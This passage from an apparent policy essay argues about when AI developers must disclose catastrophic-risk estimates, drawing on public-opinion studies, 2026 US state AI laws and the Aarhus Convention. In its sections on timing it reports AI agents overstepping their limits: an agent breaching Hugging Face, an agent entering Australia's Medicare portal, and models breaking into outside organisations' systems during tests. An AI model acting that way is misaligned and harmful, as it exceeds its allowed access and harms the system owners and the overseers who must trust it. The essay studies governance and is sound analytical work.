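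Citizens can have a real opportunity to act even when they lose. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a Utah bill that would have made large AI developers publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill cleared a House committee without dissent, but in February 2026 a White House office wrote to the state senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the Senate. Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, then won 69.5% of the vote in a June primary against a sitting state senator, and he plans to bring the bill back. Voters may have chosen him for other reasons, such as his work on data rights, but the bill's supporters have another chance within a year of losing.

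For people who value democracy for its results, the duty to disclose a hazard also depends on how the public would react to the figure. People who value democracy for the equal standing it gives citizens need evidence about that reaction only to judge whether citizens have a real opportunity to act together.

### How people respond to warnings

Several researchers have tested how people respond to warnings about existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that it causes human extinction or permanently disempowers humanity. None gave people a developer's own estimate of that risk, so the results are only indirect evidence about what disclosing one would do.

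Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk that March. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, raised questions and counterarguments. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered the same questions before and after the event. Their median estimate of the existential risk from AI if AI companies were largely unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%.

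The change was smaller than those figures suggest. People chose from seven ranges, and the median moved up by one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of respondents did not change their answer. They were also an unusual audience, since they had chosen to attend an evening about a book with that title. The median answer to a similar question in a 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%. The event had no comparison group, so the arguments may have persuaded people, or people may have felt some pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard. Kestin and Soares, who were both on stage, acknowledge that pressure.

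People who had previously heard little about the subject changed their estimates the most. Nine of these 15 raised their estimates and none lowered them, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs and two lowered them. These groups are tiny, but one would expect this pattern if information matters most to people who don't already have it.

People can believe in a risk without acting on it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested which messages would make Americans most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 people, who each answered 15 questions by picking the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs and children did best. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second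 to last in most groups.

The result is weaker evidence about the company's disclosure than it might seem. One of the six themes had to rank last, even if all of them would lead people to contact their representatives. The study had no control group that saw no messages, and nobody checked whether anyone later signed anything. The messages were also short slogans, like a campaigner's. A company's admission that its own product has a one in ten chance of causing a catastrophe would be news, and it would be more credible than a slogan because it would be against the company's interest.

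Still, the result fits what people seem to pay attention to. Trippenbach and colleagues report that internet searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to AI. They suggest that people avoid reminders of death and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. They also cite research finding that when the public pays little attention to an issue, elites and institutions settle it. So even if citizens have the power to pass a law, they may not use that power.

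The results of one controlled experiment are more hopeful. In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, Johanna describes her Oxford master's dissertation, in which she randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups. One group read nothing, and the others each read an article about catastrophic risks from AI, written to be frightening, hopeful or a mixture. The frightening article raised people's sense of the risk most, and the share who gave existential risk the highest rating rose from 2% to 9%. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, with no significant difference between them. The frightening article also increased support for a proposed six-month pause in some AI development the most. Readers of the frightening and hopeful articles were somewhat more likely to say they would look for more information or talk to others about the risks.

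Random assignment makes it likely that the articles caused these differences. It can't show that fear or hope did, because there was only one article of each kind and they may have differed in other ways. Johanna says that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses and asks readers to be cautious. Her participants also stated only opinions and intentions, minutes after reading. But a change in stated opinion still matters to a legislature that watches the polls.

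The hopeful article described efforts to reduce the risk, and its readers thought regulation would be more effective. Hart and Feldman (2016), in *The Influence of Climate Change Efficacy Messages and Efficacy Beliefs*, looked more closely at this kind of belief in the case of climate change. They separated three things a person might doubt: whether she can take political action, whether the government would respond, and whether its policies would work. They assigned 1,426 Americans to read either nothing or one of six invented news stories, each encouraging or discouraging about one of these points.

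Only two of the six stories clearly changed the belief they addressed. One that described many people as able to act raised readers' confidence in their own ability to 4.87 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.51 among people who read nothing. One that described the government as unresponsive lowered confidence in its responsiveness from 3.35 to 3.02. People who held any of the three beliefs more strongly were more willing to contact officials, protest or donate, but the changes in belief from these two stories shifted that willingness by only about a tenth of a point. Hart and Feldman did not assign the beliefs, so politically active people may simply be more confident.

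*The horror of today and the terror of tomorrow* (Uysal, Martinez and Vestergren, 2024) reports four studies of climate activism in Germany, with 1,027 participants in total. People who expected worse climate disasters were more willing to take part in peaceful action. In the two experiments, there was no evidence that the expectation caused the willingness, and people may worry more because they are already activists. The samples were mostly young, female and left-wing, so the finding may not hold for a whole electorate.

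The experiments suggest that disclosing the company's figure would probably increase public concern and support for regulation, but it is much less certain that many people would then act. This uncertainty weakens the argument that disclosure is justified by its results, though a legislature can respond to public opinion without a mass movement. It does not weaken the argument from citizens' equal standing.

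### Votes and laws in 2026

American politics in 2026 gives better evidence of what citizens can do than any survey experiment. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports a nationally representative survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points. Of those surveyed, 65% said that the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 53% of Republicans, and only 8% said it had done too much. The question covered AI regulation in general, so someone who wanted more of it because of deepfakes or job losses might still oppose stopping a launch.

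In the midterm elections that November, many people voted against the AI industry, mostly over data centres. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* reports that ten states had 41 local measures on restricting data centres on the ballot, and voters sided against the industry in all but one. In an NBC exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that voters still cared more about the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy. A lobbyist for AI safety told them that data centres stood for people's fear of losing their jobs and of rising energy prices. This agrees with the message tests, in which concrete harms did better than extinction. It also shows that many people will vote to restrict AI when they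 can see what it is doing to them, but they cannot see a risk estimate in a company's files.

States have passed many AI laws, some of which require developers to disclose safety information. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites the trade group's count of 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which states enacted 131. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. In 2026 the same trade group asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law, but he signed it. The industry fared better in Colorado, which in May replaced its AI Act with a law that, according to a privacy group quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), removes many safety and testing requirements.

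Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by early December 2026. The pending bill that would matter most to the resident is the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House in July. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's briefing, the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Such an order could stop the launch in the invented example. The Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, is rewriting the bill, mainly to preserve stronger state laws, but her Republican co-author has not yet agreed to the changes.

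The AI Kill Switch Act, which two House members also introduced in July, would not help the resident in time. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident. But the bill applies only to systems that companies offer to others, and only to incidents outside structured testing. It would not cover an unlaunched system, however dangerous the developer thought it was.

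The new Congress might go further. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats will hold at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate from January. President Trump can veto their bills, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so they would need Republican votes.

Trump's answer to the risk was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he and the heads of six technology companies signed in September 2026. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company can break it without breaking the law. Citizens had no vote on it and cannot enforce it, although they can judge the president who chose it over a statute. A developer therefore couldn't cite its signing of the accord as proof that the public had already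 dealt with the danger.

American citizens therefore have a real chance to decide, though no one could promise the resident that they would succeed. They have elected people who propose to give the government power to stop a launch, and states have passed laws against the industry's wishes. But the bills introduced in July were still pending more than four months later, so even a well-informed public could run out of time.

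### Power that begins with the news

If no official can yet order a developer to stop, that may be because nobody outside the company knows officials need that power, just as nobody builds a defence against a comet they haven't heard of. This weakens the argument a developer might make that citizens have no power its assessment could help them use.

The AI Kill Switch Act is a small example. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A complicated bill takes more than two days to draft, so the disclosure probably led them to act sooner on an existing idea. The result was modest, as the bill was still in committee in late November, and a forecast might have less effect than the disclosure of something that had already happened. But legislators would have had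 little reason to hurry if the breach had remained secret.

So the developer has to consider both the power citizens have now and the power they could acquire after hearing the news. But an imaginable remedy isn't enough to make disclosure a duty. If the system will launch tomorrow and a new regulator would take two years to set up, citizens can't gain the power to stop this launch by hearing the news, though they might gain it in time for the next one.

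Citizens can also use the facts to hold people accountable after prevention has failed. If the company launches a system with a 10% risk of catastrophe, there is a 90% chance that none occurs. Citizens will then still be able to ask who exposed them to the danger, vote out the officials who allowed it, and pass a law before the company tries again. If the figure is still secret, they will think that nothing much happened, because there will be no damage to prompt questions. The executives may also conclude that they judged the risk well.

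This reason for disclosure applies only where somebody is responsible. No one causes an asteroid impact, so citizens could hold officials accountable only for failing to look for the asteroid or prepare for it. This reason also supports a weaker conclusion than that of the democratic argument, since a company could satisfy it by publishing the assessment after the launch. And if the catastrophe kills everyone, nobody will be left to give or demand an explanation.

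### People without a vote

The invented country has 300 million people. A worldwide catastrophe would endanger about eight billion, so more than 95% of the people at risk would have no vote on the law.

A teacher who lives abroad is left out, because the democratic argument begins with an equal part in the decisions that bind people, and the law in the developer's country does not bind her. Some democratic theorists believe that everyone whom a decision affects should have a say in it, which would give her as strong a claim as any voter. But a country's interest rates and farm subsidies also affect foreigners, and few people would let foreigners vote on them. Limiting the principle to decisions that endanger foreigners' lives would still cover the launch. There is no legislature in which she could use her say, though, so the principle does more to give her a reason to want an international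 body than to help her use the figure today.

She has a better democratic claim through her own state, because she helps to choose its government, which could keep the system out of its market, put pressure on the developer's government or propose a treaty. Her claim is weaker than that of the developer's fellow citizens because her state has less control over the launch. If the company told only its own regulator, in confidence, she would get almost nothing from it, because that regulator answers to another country's voters.

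Her individual claims are as strong as the resident's, because the company endangers her just as much, she too has a life to plan, and a false figure would deceive her just as badly. Both grounds therefore support telling her, but the individual ground is the stronger reason. A foreigner who has settled in the developer's country has a democratic claim nearly as strong as a citizen's, because she has to obey its laws and can petition, protest and give evidence even though she can't vote.

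People living under an autocracy are bound by laws they have no part in making, and fear can keep those who want to protest from doing so. Uysal and colleagues cite research in Russia, Hong Kong and Turkey linking the expected dangers of activism to greater fear. They also cite a study of Egyptian activists during the Arab Spring, in which those who identified more strongly with the movement gave less weight to government punishment and were more willing to protest again. News of a hazard might therefore help some people gain a say in making laws, but it might also lead others to protest and be imprisoned.

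A ruler who denies a person a say wrongs him, and that wrong can't cancel his right to one. But his democratic claim against a developer is weaker than that of a resident of a democracy. In a democracy, the developer's silence matters because it stops citizens from answering a question that is theirs to answer. His ruler has already stopped him, so the developer's silence takes little more from him unless disclosure would give people a real chance to force the ruler to act. If the developer tells only the ruler, it adds to the power of someone who already has too much. On the democratic ground, then, his complaint is mainly against his government. The individual ground doesn't depend on how a country is governed, so his claim to an honest figure for the risk is as strong as the resident's.

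Children are a different case, because denying a baby the vote does not wrong her. She has no plans that the news could change and no beliefs about AI that anyone could make false, so neither ground gives her a claim to hear the figure. But she probably has more years to lose than anyone else. Just as a doctor tells parents about their baby's illness, the company owes them the information they need to plan for her. Voters also decide on her behalf, which is another reason to inform them, and they may be quite willing to do so. In tests by Trippenbach and colleagues, messages about children were the second choice of people without children, although these messages concerned more familiar dangers than extinction.

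A child's own claims to disclosure grow as she gets older. A girl of 16 can already plan a career, and the company can deceive her. She will vote in two years, so Marciel's right to information might already cover her. A girl of 12 will have no say over a launch next year, but she will live under whatever law the adults pass. When she can vote, she will be entitled to ask why they passed it, but she won't be able to find out if nobody has published the assessment by then.

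### A rival abroad

The citizens of a democracy may be able to stop a developer in their own country but not one abroad. The domestic developer could then argue that a law would achieve nothing, because a foreign rival would launch a similar system anyway, and that citizens therefore have nothing to decide.

In the invented example, at a 10% risk, a law stopping the launch avoids an expected loss of 10 and costs 2. But if the home company stopped, a rival might launch an equally dangerous system that it would not otherwise have launched. If there is a 50% chance of this, the law avoids an expected loss of 5 and is still worth passing. It stops being worthwhile only if the chance is above 80%.

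If the rival will launch regardless of what the home company does, the home company's system adds to the danger. Two independent 10% risks give a 19% chance of at least one catastrophe. The law would reduce that to 10%, which avoids an expected loss of about 9. So it matters whether the rival would launch instead of the home company or alongside it, and whether the two systems share a fault that would make both fail. Citizens can't judge this without the facts, and a company that wants to launch has a motive to exaggerate the rival's plans.

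Citizens can also try to hold the rival back. Lau and colleagues report that in November 2026 members of both American parties were trying to attach limits on AI chip exports to the annual defence bill. One proposal would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. Voters need the true figure to decide how much trade to give up for such limits, or what to offer in a treaty. Publication would also reach people in the rival's country. If the rival's system probably has the same fault, their government might be the one able to stop it.

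Both grounds therefore hold in the ordinary version of this case. In the extreme version, the rival is certain to replace the home company, no export limit or treaty could stop it, and everyone outside the company already knows this. A vote on the launch would then decide only which company creates the danger. Citizens could still ask their government how it let this happen, and the resident would still have plans to make.

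## What must be disclosed, to whom and when

A developer that accepts a duty to disclose still has to decide which parts of its assessment to release, to whom and by when. In the invented example, the company's staff will have recorded more than the 10% figure, including how they reached it, what they did to make the system safer and how far they trust their own tests. Some of this would help anyone who wanted to cause the catastrophe on purpose.

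### The company's files, item by item

The resident could claim an item from these files to protect herself, plan her life, avoid being deceived, or help decide on a law.

| Item in the files | Self-protection | Planning | Not being deceived | Lawmaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether and how the harm would reach her | Yes | Yes | If the company has implied that she is safe | Yes, for everyone at risk |
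| Precautions she can take | Yes | No | If the company has recommended any | Hardly |
| The chance of a catastrophe | Only to judge whether a precaution is worthwhile | Yes | If the company has given or implied another figure | Yes |
| The likely date | Only to time a precaution | Yes | If the company has given or implied another date | Yes |
| How uncertain the estimate is, and why | No | Rarely | If the company has sounded surer than it is | Yes |
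| The safeguards and how well they did in tests | No | No | If the company has praised them | Yes |
| Safer or later versions, and their cost | No | No | If the company has denied that there are any | Yes |
| What a law could change | No | No | If the company has said that a law would be useless | Yes |
| Instructions for causing the harm | No | No | No | No |

The resident can take no precautions, so her individual claim to be told the chance and the date rests on her need to plan and the company's duty to be honest. What honesty requires depends entirely on what the company has already said, so a company that advertises its safeguards may owe the public its test results.

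Lawmakers need to know how uncertain the estimate is because uncertainty can change which law is best. Suppose the 10% is an average, with half the company's assessors putting the risk at 1% and half at 19%. A further test would show who is right, but would add a loss of 0.3. On the earlier figures, a catastrophe is a loss of 100 and a ban a loss of 2. If the legislature bans the system now, it loses 2. If it orders the test and bans the system only if the risk turns out to be 19%, the expected loss is 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.8, so the test is better. But if all the assessors agreed on 10%, the test would reveal nothing new, and an immediate ban would be better. A legislature that hears only "10%" can't tell which situation it is in. The couple deciding whether to have a child can manage with the average, because they have no power to order a test.

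Information about alternatives matters for a similar reason. If a redesign costing 1 would cut the risk from 10% to 0.5%, requiring it by law would bring an expected loss of 1.5, which is also better than a ban. The company may be happy to publish this option if doing so saves the product, but it has a motive to omit it if the redesign would let a rival launch first.

Finally, lawmakers need to know what a law could still change. If the company plans to run copies of the system in ten countries from the first day, a law passed a week after launch may come too late, so the legislature needs to know about the plan before it sets its timetable.

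Few voters would read the full assessment, and Marciel's account of what citizens need leaves open how much detail they could use. The company could publish a page that anyone can follow and attach the assessment, without the dangerous parts, for journalists, scientists and voters who want it.

### Details that would help someone cause the harm

Neither the democratic nor the individual ground entitles anyone to instructions for causing the harm. People deciding whether to allow a chemical plant near their town need to know how many of them a leak could kill, but they don't need a diagram showing which valve to open to cause one. For an AI system, the equivalent of that diagram would be a method for making a weapon that the system worked out during testing, the wording that gets a user past its safeguards, or an unrepaired weakness.

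Publishing such details would do harm without improving any decision. At a risk of 10%, the law saves 8 whether or not the public has read the instructions. If reading them helped somebody raise the chance of a similar catastrophe elsewhere by a tenth of a percentage point, publication would add an expected loss of 0.1.

But a company could hide almost anything by calling it dangerous. A reader of Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, which calls for AI companies to disclose more, objected that transparency can leak sensitive information to other laboratories and hostile states, and asked for practical ways to prevent this. Companies can sometimes disclose how large a danger is without revealing how to cause it. According to Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, Anthropic said in 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws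 unknown to the software's developers. Instead of releasing the model widely, it gave access to a few operators of critical infrastructure and committed $100 million to help them strengthen their systems. The public learned that the danger existed without getting a list of the flaws.

Someone outside the company still has to check the figure, and that may require seeing the dangerous details. An independent examiner could read everything and publish only a conclusion. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* provides a version of this. It entitles an auditor to unredacted material but lets the developer forbid copying and require the auditor to work on its premises. However, the auditor mainly judges whether the developer has complied with the law, so an audit could be faultless without anyone testing whether 10% was the right number.

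### Two duties in the Aarhus Convention

European environmental law already treats warning people and involving them in a decision as separate duties. The Aarhus Convention is a 1998 treaty on public access to environmental information for the region of the UN's Economic Commission for Europe. Britain ratified it in 2005, and the Foreign and Commonwealth Office published the text as *Convention on Access to Information, Public Participation in Decision-Making* (2005).

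Article 5(1)(c) requires public authorities to act immediately when there is an imminent threat to human health or the environment, whether people or nature caused it. They must give the people who may be affected all the information the authorities hold that could enable the public "to take measures to prevent or mitigate harm". As adopted, the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1367/2006* (2006), which applied the Convention to the EU's own institutions, also limited the duty to information that could enable such measures.

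Article 6 covers decisions about whether to permit activities such as refineries and nuclear power stations. The authorities must inform the public concerned early in the procedure, give people enough time to prepare and allow participation "when all options are open". The information must include at least a description of the activity and its significant effects, the measures planned to prevent or reduce those effects, the main alternatives the applicant studied and a non-technical summary. These requirements closely match those for lawmaking in the table. The article does not make the duty depend on whether residents could protect themselves.

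If the emergency duty applied to the invented example, it would probably not help the resident. Voting for a ban could arguably count as a measure to prevent harm, since the Convention's definition of the public includes associations and groups as well as individuals. But the duty begins only when a threat is imminent. For a launch, that might mean the last few days, which is enough time for a family to leave a flooding valley but hardly enough for a parliament to pass a law, and by then all the options that Article 6 is meant to keep open have closed.

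The Convention also lets more people take part in a decision than a vote does. The public concerned means those whom a decision affects or is likely to affect, or who have an interest in it, and Article 3(9) forbids discrimination by citizenship, nationality or domicile. The teacher abroad would therefore be able to take part in such a procedure, though with less say than a voter has. The authority must take due account of the public's comments and publish its decision with reasons, but it can still decide against everyone who commented.

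The Convention's duties are hard to transfer to an AI company. They bind states, which under Article 5(6) need only encourage companies to inform the public regularly about their environmental impact. The public learns about a refinery mainly because its owner has to give the authority the facts when applying for a permit. If an AI launch needs no permit, the authority receives no such application. The Convention's definition of a public authority also leaves out bodies acting in a legislative capacity, although its preamble invites legislatures to follow the same principles.

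Even so, the Convention contains a useful rule about commercial secrets. Article 4(4) lets an authority refuse a request for information if disclosure would harm public security or confidential business interests, among other things. But information about emissions that is relevant to protecting the environment "shall be disclosed" despite a company's commercial interest. The authority must also interpret the reasons for refusal narrowly and release any information it can separate from the confidential part. The rule makes sense because a factory can reasonably keep its recipe private, but its emissions affect other people. By the same reasoning, a developer could keep its training methods secret for commercial reasons, but would have to disclose the risk that its system imposes on everyone.

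### Whether telling officials is enough

Under the Aarhus Convention, what a company tells the authorities may become available to anyone who asks. Keeping a disclosure among officials, instead of telling the public, has real advantages. The legislature gains the full 0.8 from the assessment, there is no panic buying, and fewer people see the dangerous details. Citizens also elect representatives partly so that they don't have to read assessments themselves.

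If only legislators are told the size of a risk, voters can't judge how they acted on it, and the right vote can look wrong. Suppose legislators learn in confidence that the risk is 10% and pass a law that costs 2 and avoids an expected loss of 10. Voters who still think the risk is 1% will see a law that cost 2 to avoid an expected loss of 1. A challenger at the next election can call it a waste, and the legislators can't explain why it wasn't. Voters may therefore punish legislators for acting on the information, which undermines the claim that legislators can be trusted to act on it.

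It also leaves them hearing only one side. When a company tells a committee in confidence about a 10% risk, it can send its own experts to argue that the figure is too pessimistic or that a ban would hand the market to a rival. The scientists and campaigners who might disagree don't know there is anything to discuss.

A defender of official disclosure could propose giving the figure to a committee with members from every party, so that the opposition can raise the alarm if the government does nothing. This would help, but an opposition politician who says the government is ignoring a grave danger she isn't allowed to describe sounds much like one exaggerating to win votes. The defender could also propose publishing everything after two or three years. If that came before the next election, voters could at least hold their representatives to account, but they would have had no part in the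 decision.

So disclosing a hazard only to officials doesn't satisfy the democratic ground. It doesn't satisfy the individual ground either, since the couple can't plan around a number that only the regulator has. Officials should still receive more information than the public, including the dangerous details, and should often receive it first.

Some evidence suggests that publicity changes what companies do. *Whose Risks Count?* cites research finding that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to disclose their safety records in financial filings, and that AI companies narrowed their systems' error gaps after an independent audit published them. The paper also found that companies' securities filings, which follow investors' interests, rarely covered harms to society at large. It matched 1,901 AI incidents with filings from before and after them. The filings covered the type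 of risk involved in 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but in only 2% of societal harms, such as damage to the supply of reliable information. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

The study's explanation is that a failure hurts the company, whereas no particular person can hold a company to account for a harm that falls on everyone. Language models did most of the sorting, but a person's labels agreed closely with theirs on samples. Companies may also mention a catastrophe to investors more readily than damage to public debate, since a catastrophe would ruin the companies too. Even so, it would be unwise to expect a developer to disclose a shared risk when no law requires it.

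### What the law required in December 2026

Three American states have passed nearly identical laws on catastrophic risk from AI. All three set the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The laws cover developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and place the main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

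| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Public | Safety framework; report on each new model, summarising risk assessments and their results | The same | The same, plus a summary and redacted copy of a yearly audit, within 30 days of the developer receiving it |
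| Officials only | Incident reports; a summary, normally every three months, of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | The same | The same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| First yearly summary of incidents, without names | 2027 | 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |

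AGORA, a database of AI laws, has an unofficial copy of California's provisions, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York replaced its original act with the present version in March 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). SB 315 is now the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers.

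All three laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those a developer made reasonably and in good faith. This puts much of the duty not to deceive into law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the state's attorney general can sue, so a resident who is lied to has no claim of her own.

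The laws do less for the resident as a citizen. The developer has to publish its report on a new model "before, or concurrently with," making the model available to others, so it can publish on the morning of the launch. The report must summarise the developer's risk assessments and their results, but the laws don't require an assessment to produce a probability. The developer might report that the system exceeded one of the developer's own thresholds and that it had applied safeguards, without giving a probability.

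The public learns even less if the danger comes from a model that the company uses only internally. The developer doesn't have to publish a report on the model, because it has not released it. Its published framework must still describe how it assesses and manages such risks, and New York requires the description to be detailed. The developer also sends the state a summary of any assessment, normally every three months, but each state exempts these summaries from its public records law. In California, the officials who receive them must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The provision allowing California officials to send reports to the legislature covers incidents and employees' complaints, but does not mention these summaries. So legislators might never see the invented company's figure, although the argument for official disclosure assumes that they would.

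The officials who do receive the disclosures couldn't stop the launch either. As a Just Security article points out, the state laws require companies to describe what they do about a risk but give regulators no power to halt a deployment. The article proposes letting a regulator test a model before release and pause it if the danger is too great. This would give disclosure to officials a purpose and create something like the permit decision that the Aarhus procedure depends on.

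Under the EU's broader rules, incident reports also go to officials. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, normally requires providers of high-risk systems to report a serious incident to national authorities within 15 days, and requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report one to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Providers of general-purpose models must also document what their models can do and take steps to reduce the gravest risks. The EU could not enforce these duties until August 2026, and Just Security complains that neither the Act nor its guidance specifies how far providers must reduce the risks.

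American developers may have to tell the public less than the table suggests. A presidential order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impose more than a minimal burden, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the laws of California and New York could be prime targets.

### Before exposure and before the decision

A warning reaches a worker in time if it comes before she breathes the fumes. American AI companies' safety reports have not always met even that standard. According to Transformer, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety test results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without publishing a safety report. The state laws should end this practice by requiring a report no later than launch, so that customers can read it before they sign up.

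A citizen needs the information earlier, and how much earlier depends on how quickly the legislature acts. Suppose the invented launch is 12 months away, a bill normally takes seven months, and a regulator needs two more to start enforcing it. The company then has three months to publish. If it waits six months, a bill that passes on schedule will still come too late. An individual's deadline is sometimes earlier still. The couple may be deciding about a child this week, and among 300 million people someone is always about to make an irreversible choice. People's need to plan is therefore a reason to publish as soon as possible, although each person loses only a little by waiting.

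Two incidents in 2026 show how long news can take to reach the people who need it. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it 84 days later, on 10 September, and a parliamentary hearing followed 26 days after that, on 6 October. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of outside organisations during tests dating back to April.

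In both cases, the exposure was over before anyone outside could have received a warning, but disclosure could still have come before a decision. When the governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July, the Medicare intrusion was less than three weeks old and the first test breaches were at least two months old, but neither was public. The new law's definition of a critical safety incident would probably exclude both, because an incident has to cause death or injury, cause harm on a catastrophic scale, or involve a model that deceives its own developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent that enters a government portal and hurts nobody may meet none of these conditions. If legislators had known about the Medicare intrusion, they might have written a broader definition, or they might have decided that such incidents were too minor to report.

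This doesn't prove that either company hid anything, because a company can only disclose what it has found. The three states' deadlines also start when a developer discovers an incident, not when it happens. A 72-hour limit is of little use if a developer takes three months to notice what its agents did. A legislature that wants timely reports therefore has to require developers to monitor their systems as well as report incidents.

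Even a prompt report under the state laws might not have helped Australia. Those laws ordinarily require a report to the state's own officials, who may pass the information on to the state legislature or the federal government. California's law has no rule about telling a foreign government that an American company's agent has entered its systems.

The deadlines are also shorter for incidents than for forecasts. New York gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical incident, but a forecast of catastrophe from internal use can wait for the next quarterly summary. That order suits an emergency service, which has to respond to what has happened, but citizens deciding on a law need the forecast first, because they can still act on it. Peter Wildeford, who co-founded the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that companies should disclose new capabilities closer to the time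 they notice them, so that the public has longer to prepare.

### Reasons to wait

One good reason for a company to delay publishing a danger it has found is that the finding may be wrong. Suppose the first result puts the risk at 10%, but there is an even chance that a month's checking will expose a mistake and lower it to 0%. If a false alarm would cause a loss of 1, publishing now has an expected loss of 0.5. Suppose also that a law would be worth 8 if the finding is right. If the launch is a year away and a month's delay lowers the chance of a law by only five percentage points, waiting has an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.05 × 8 = 0.2, and the company should check first. But if the launch is so close that the same delay lowers the chance by 30 points, the expected loss from waiting is 1.2, and the company should publish now and admit its doubts.

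The company sets the launch date, however, so if it needs a month to check the figure, it can postpone the launch by a month and the public loses nothing by the delay. Checking can therefore justify delaying disclosure, but not launching before the check is done. Article 4(3)(c) of the Aarhus Convention similarly lets an authority refuse to release unfinished material if national law or custom provides for this, taking the public interest into account. That allowance ends when the material is finished, so a company given the same allowance could prolong it by keeping its assessment in draft. If the system is already running inside the company, postponing the launch doesn't remove the danger, and the company would have to stop using the system while it checks.

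Another reason to delay public disclosure is that a weakness may need repair. If a company announced exactly how an agent had entered a government portal, somebody else could get in the next day. But only the portal's owner can repair the weakness, and it has to know about it first. The need for repair is therefore a reason to keep the method from the public for some weeks and an equally strong reason to tell the owner at once. In the Australian case, it could have justified telling the public later than the government, but not any of the delay between OpenAI's discovery and its report to the government. The same applies to the organisations whose systems Anthropic's models entered.

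The need to repair a flaw first rarely justifies keeping the whole matter secret, even from the public. OpenAI could have announced that one of its agents had entered a government system without naming the system or the method, much as Anthropic described what Mythos could do before anyone had repaired the flaws it could find. Some dangers have no repair to wait for. If the only remedy for a 10% risk is to cancel or redesign the system, publishing the figure gives an attacker nothing to exploit.

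A company is a poor judge of how long to delay disclosure, because it can easily mistake its fear of embarrassment or a falling share price for prudence. It could instead tell a regulator immediately and ask for a fixed period of silence, perhaps 30 days to check a finding or 60 to repair a weakness, with publication at the end unless the regulator gave public reasons for an extension. The three state laws already require developers to report quickly and in confidence, but they don't require publication after a fixed period. The exemption from the public records laws has no end date, even though a repair takes only weeks, and the yearly summaries leave out the names of the companies. A voter who reads in 2028 that New York reviewed four critical incidents the year before won't know whose systems were involved or whether one of those companies is about to launch another system.

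## Whether the duty can be waived

A patient who tells her doctor that she doesn't want to hear her test results has waived her claim to them, and he does nothing wrong by withholding them. Neither her brother nor a majority of the other patients on the ward, nor anyone else, can waive that claim for her.

Interest theorists and will theorists can agree that a patient may waive her doctor's duty to disclose, because she both controls that duty and is usually the best judge of her own interests. But she can waive only her own claim to disclosure, and she has to know roughly what she is giving up.

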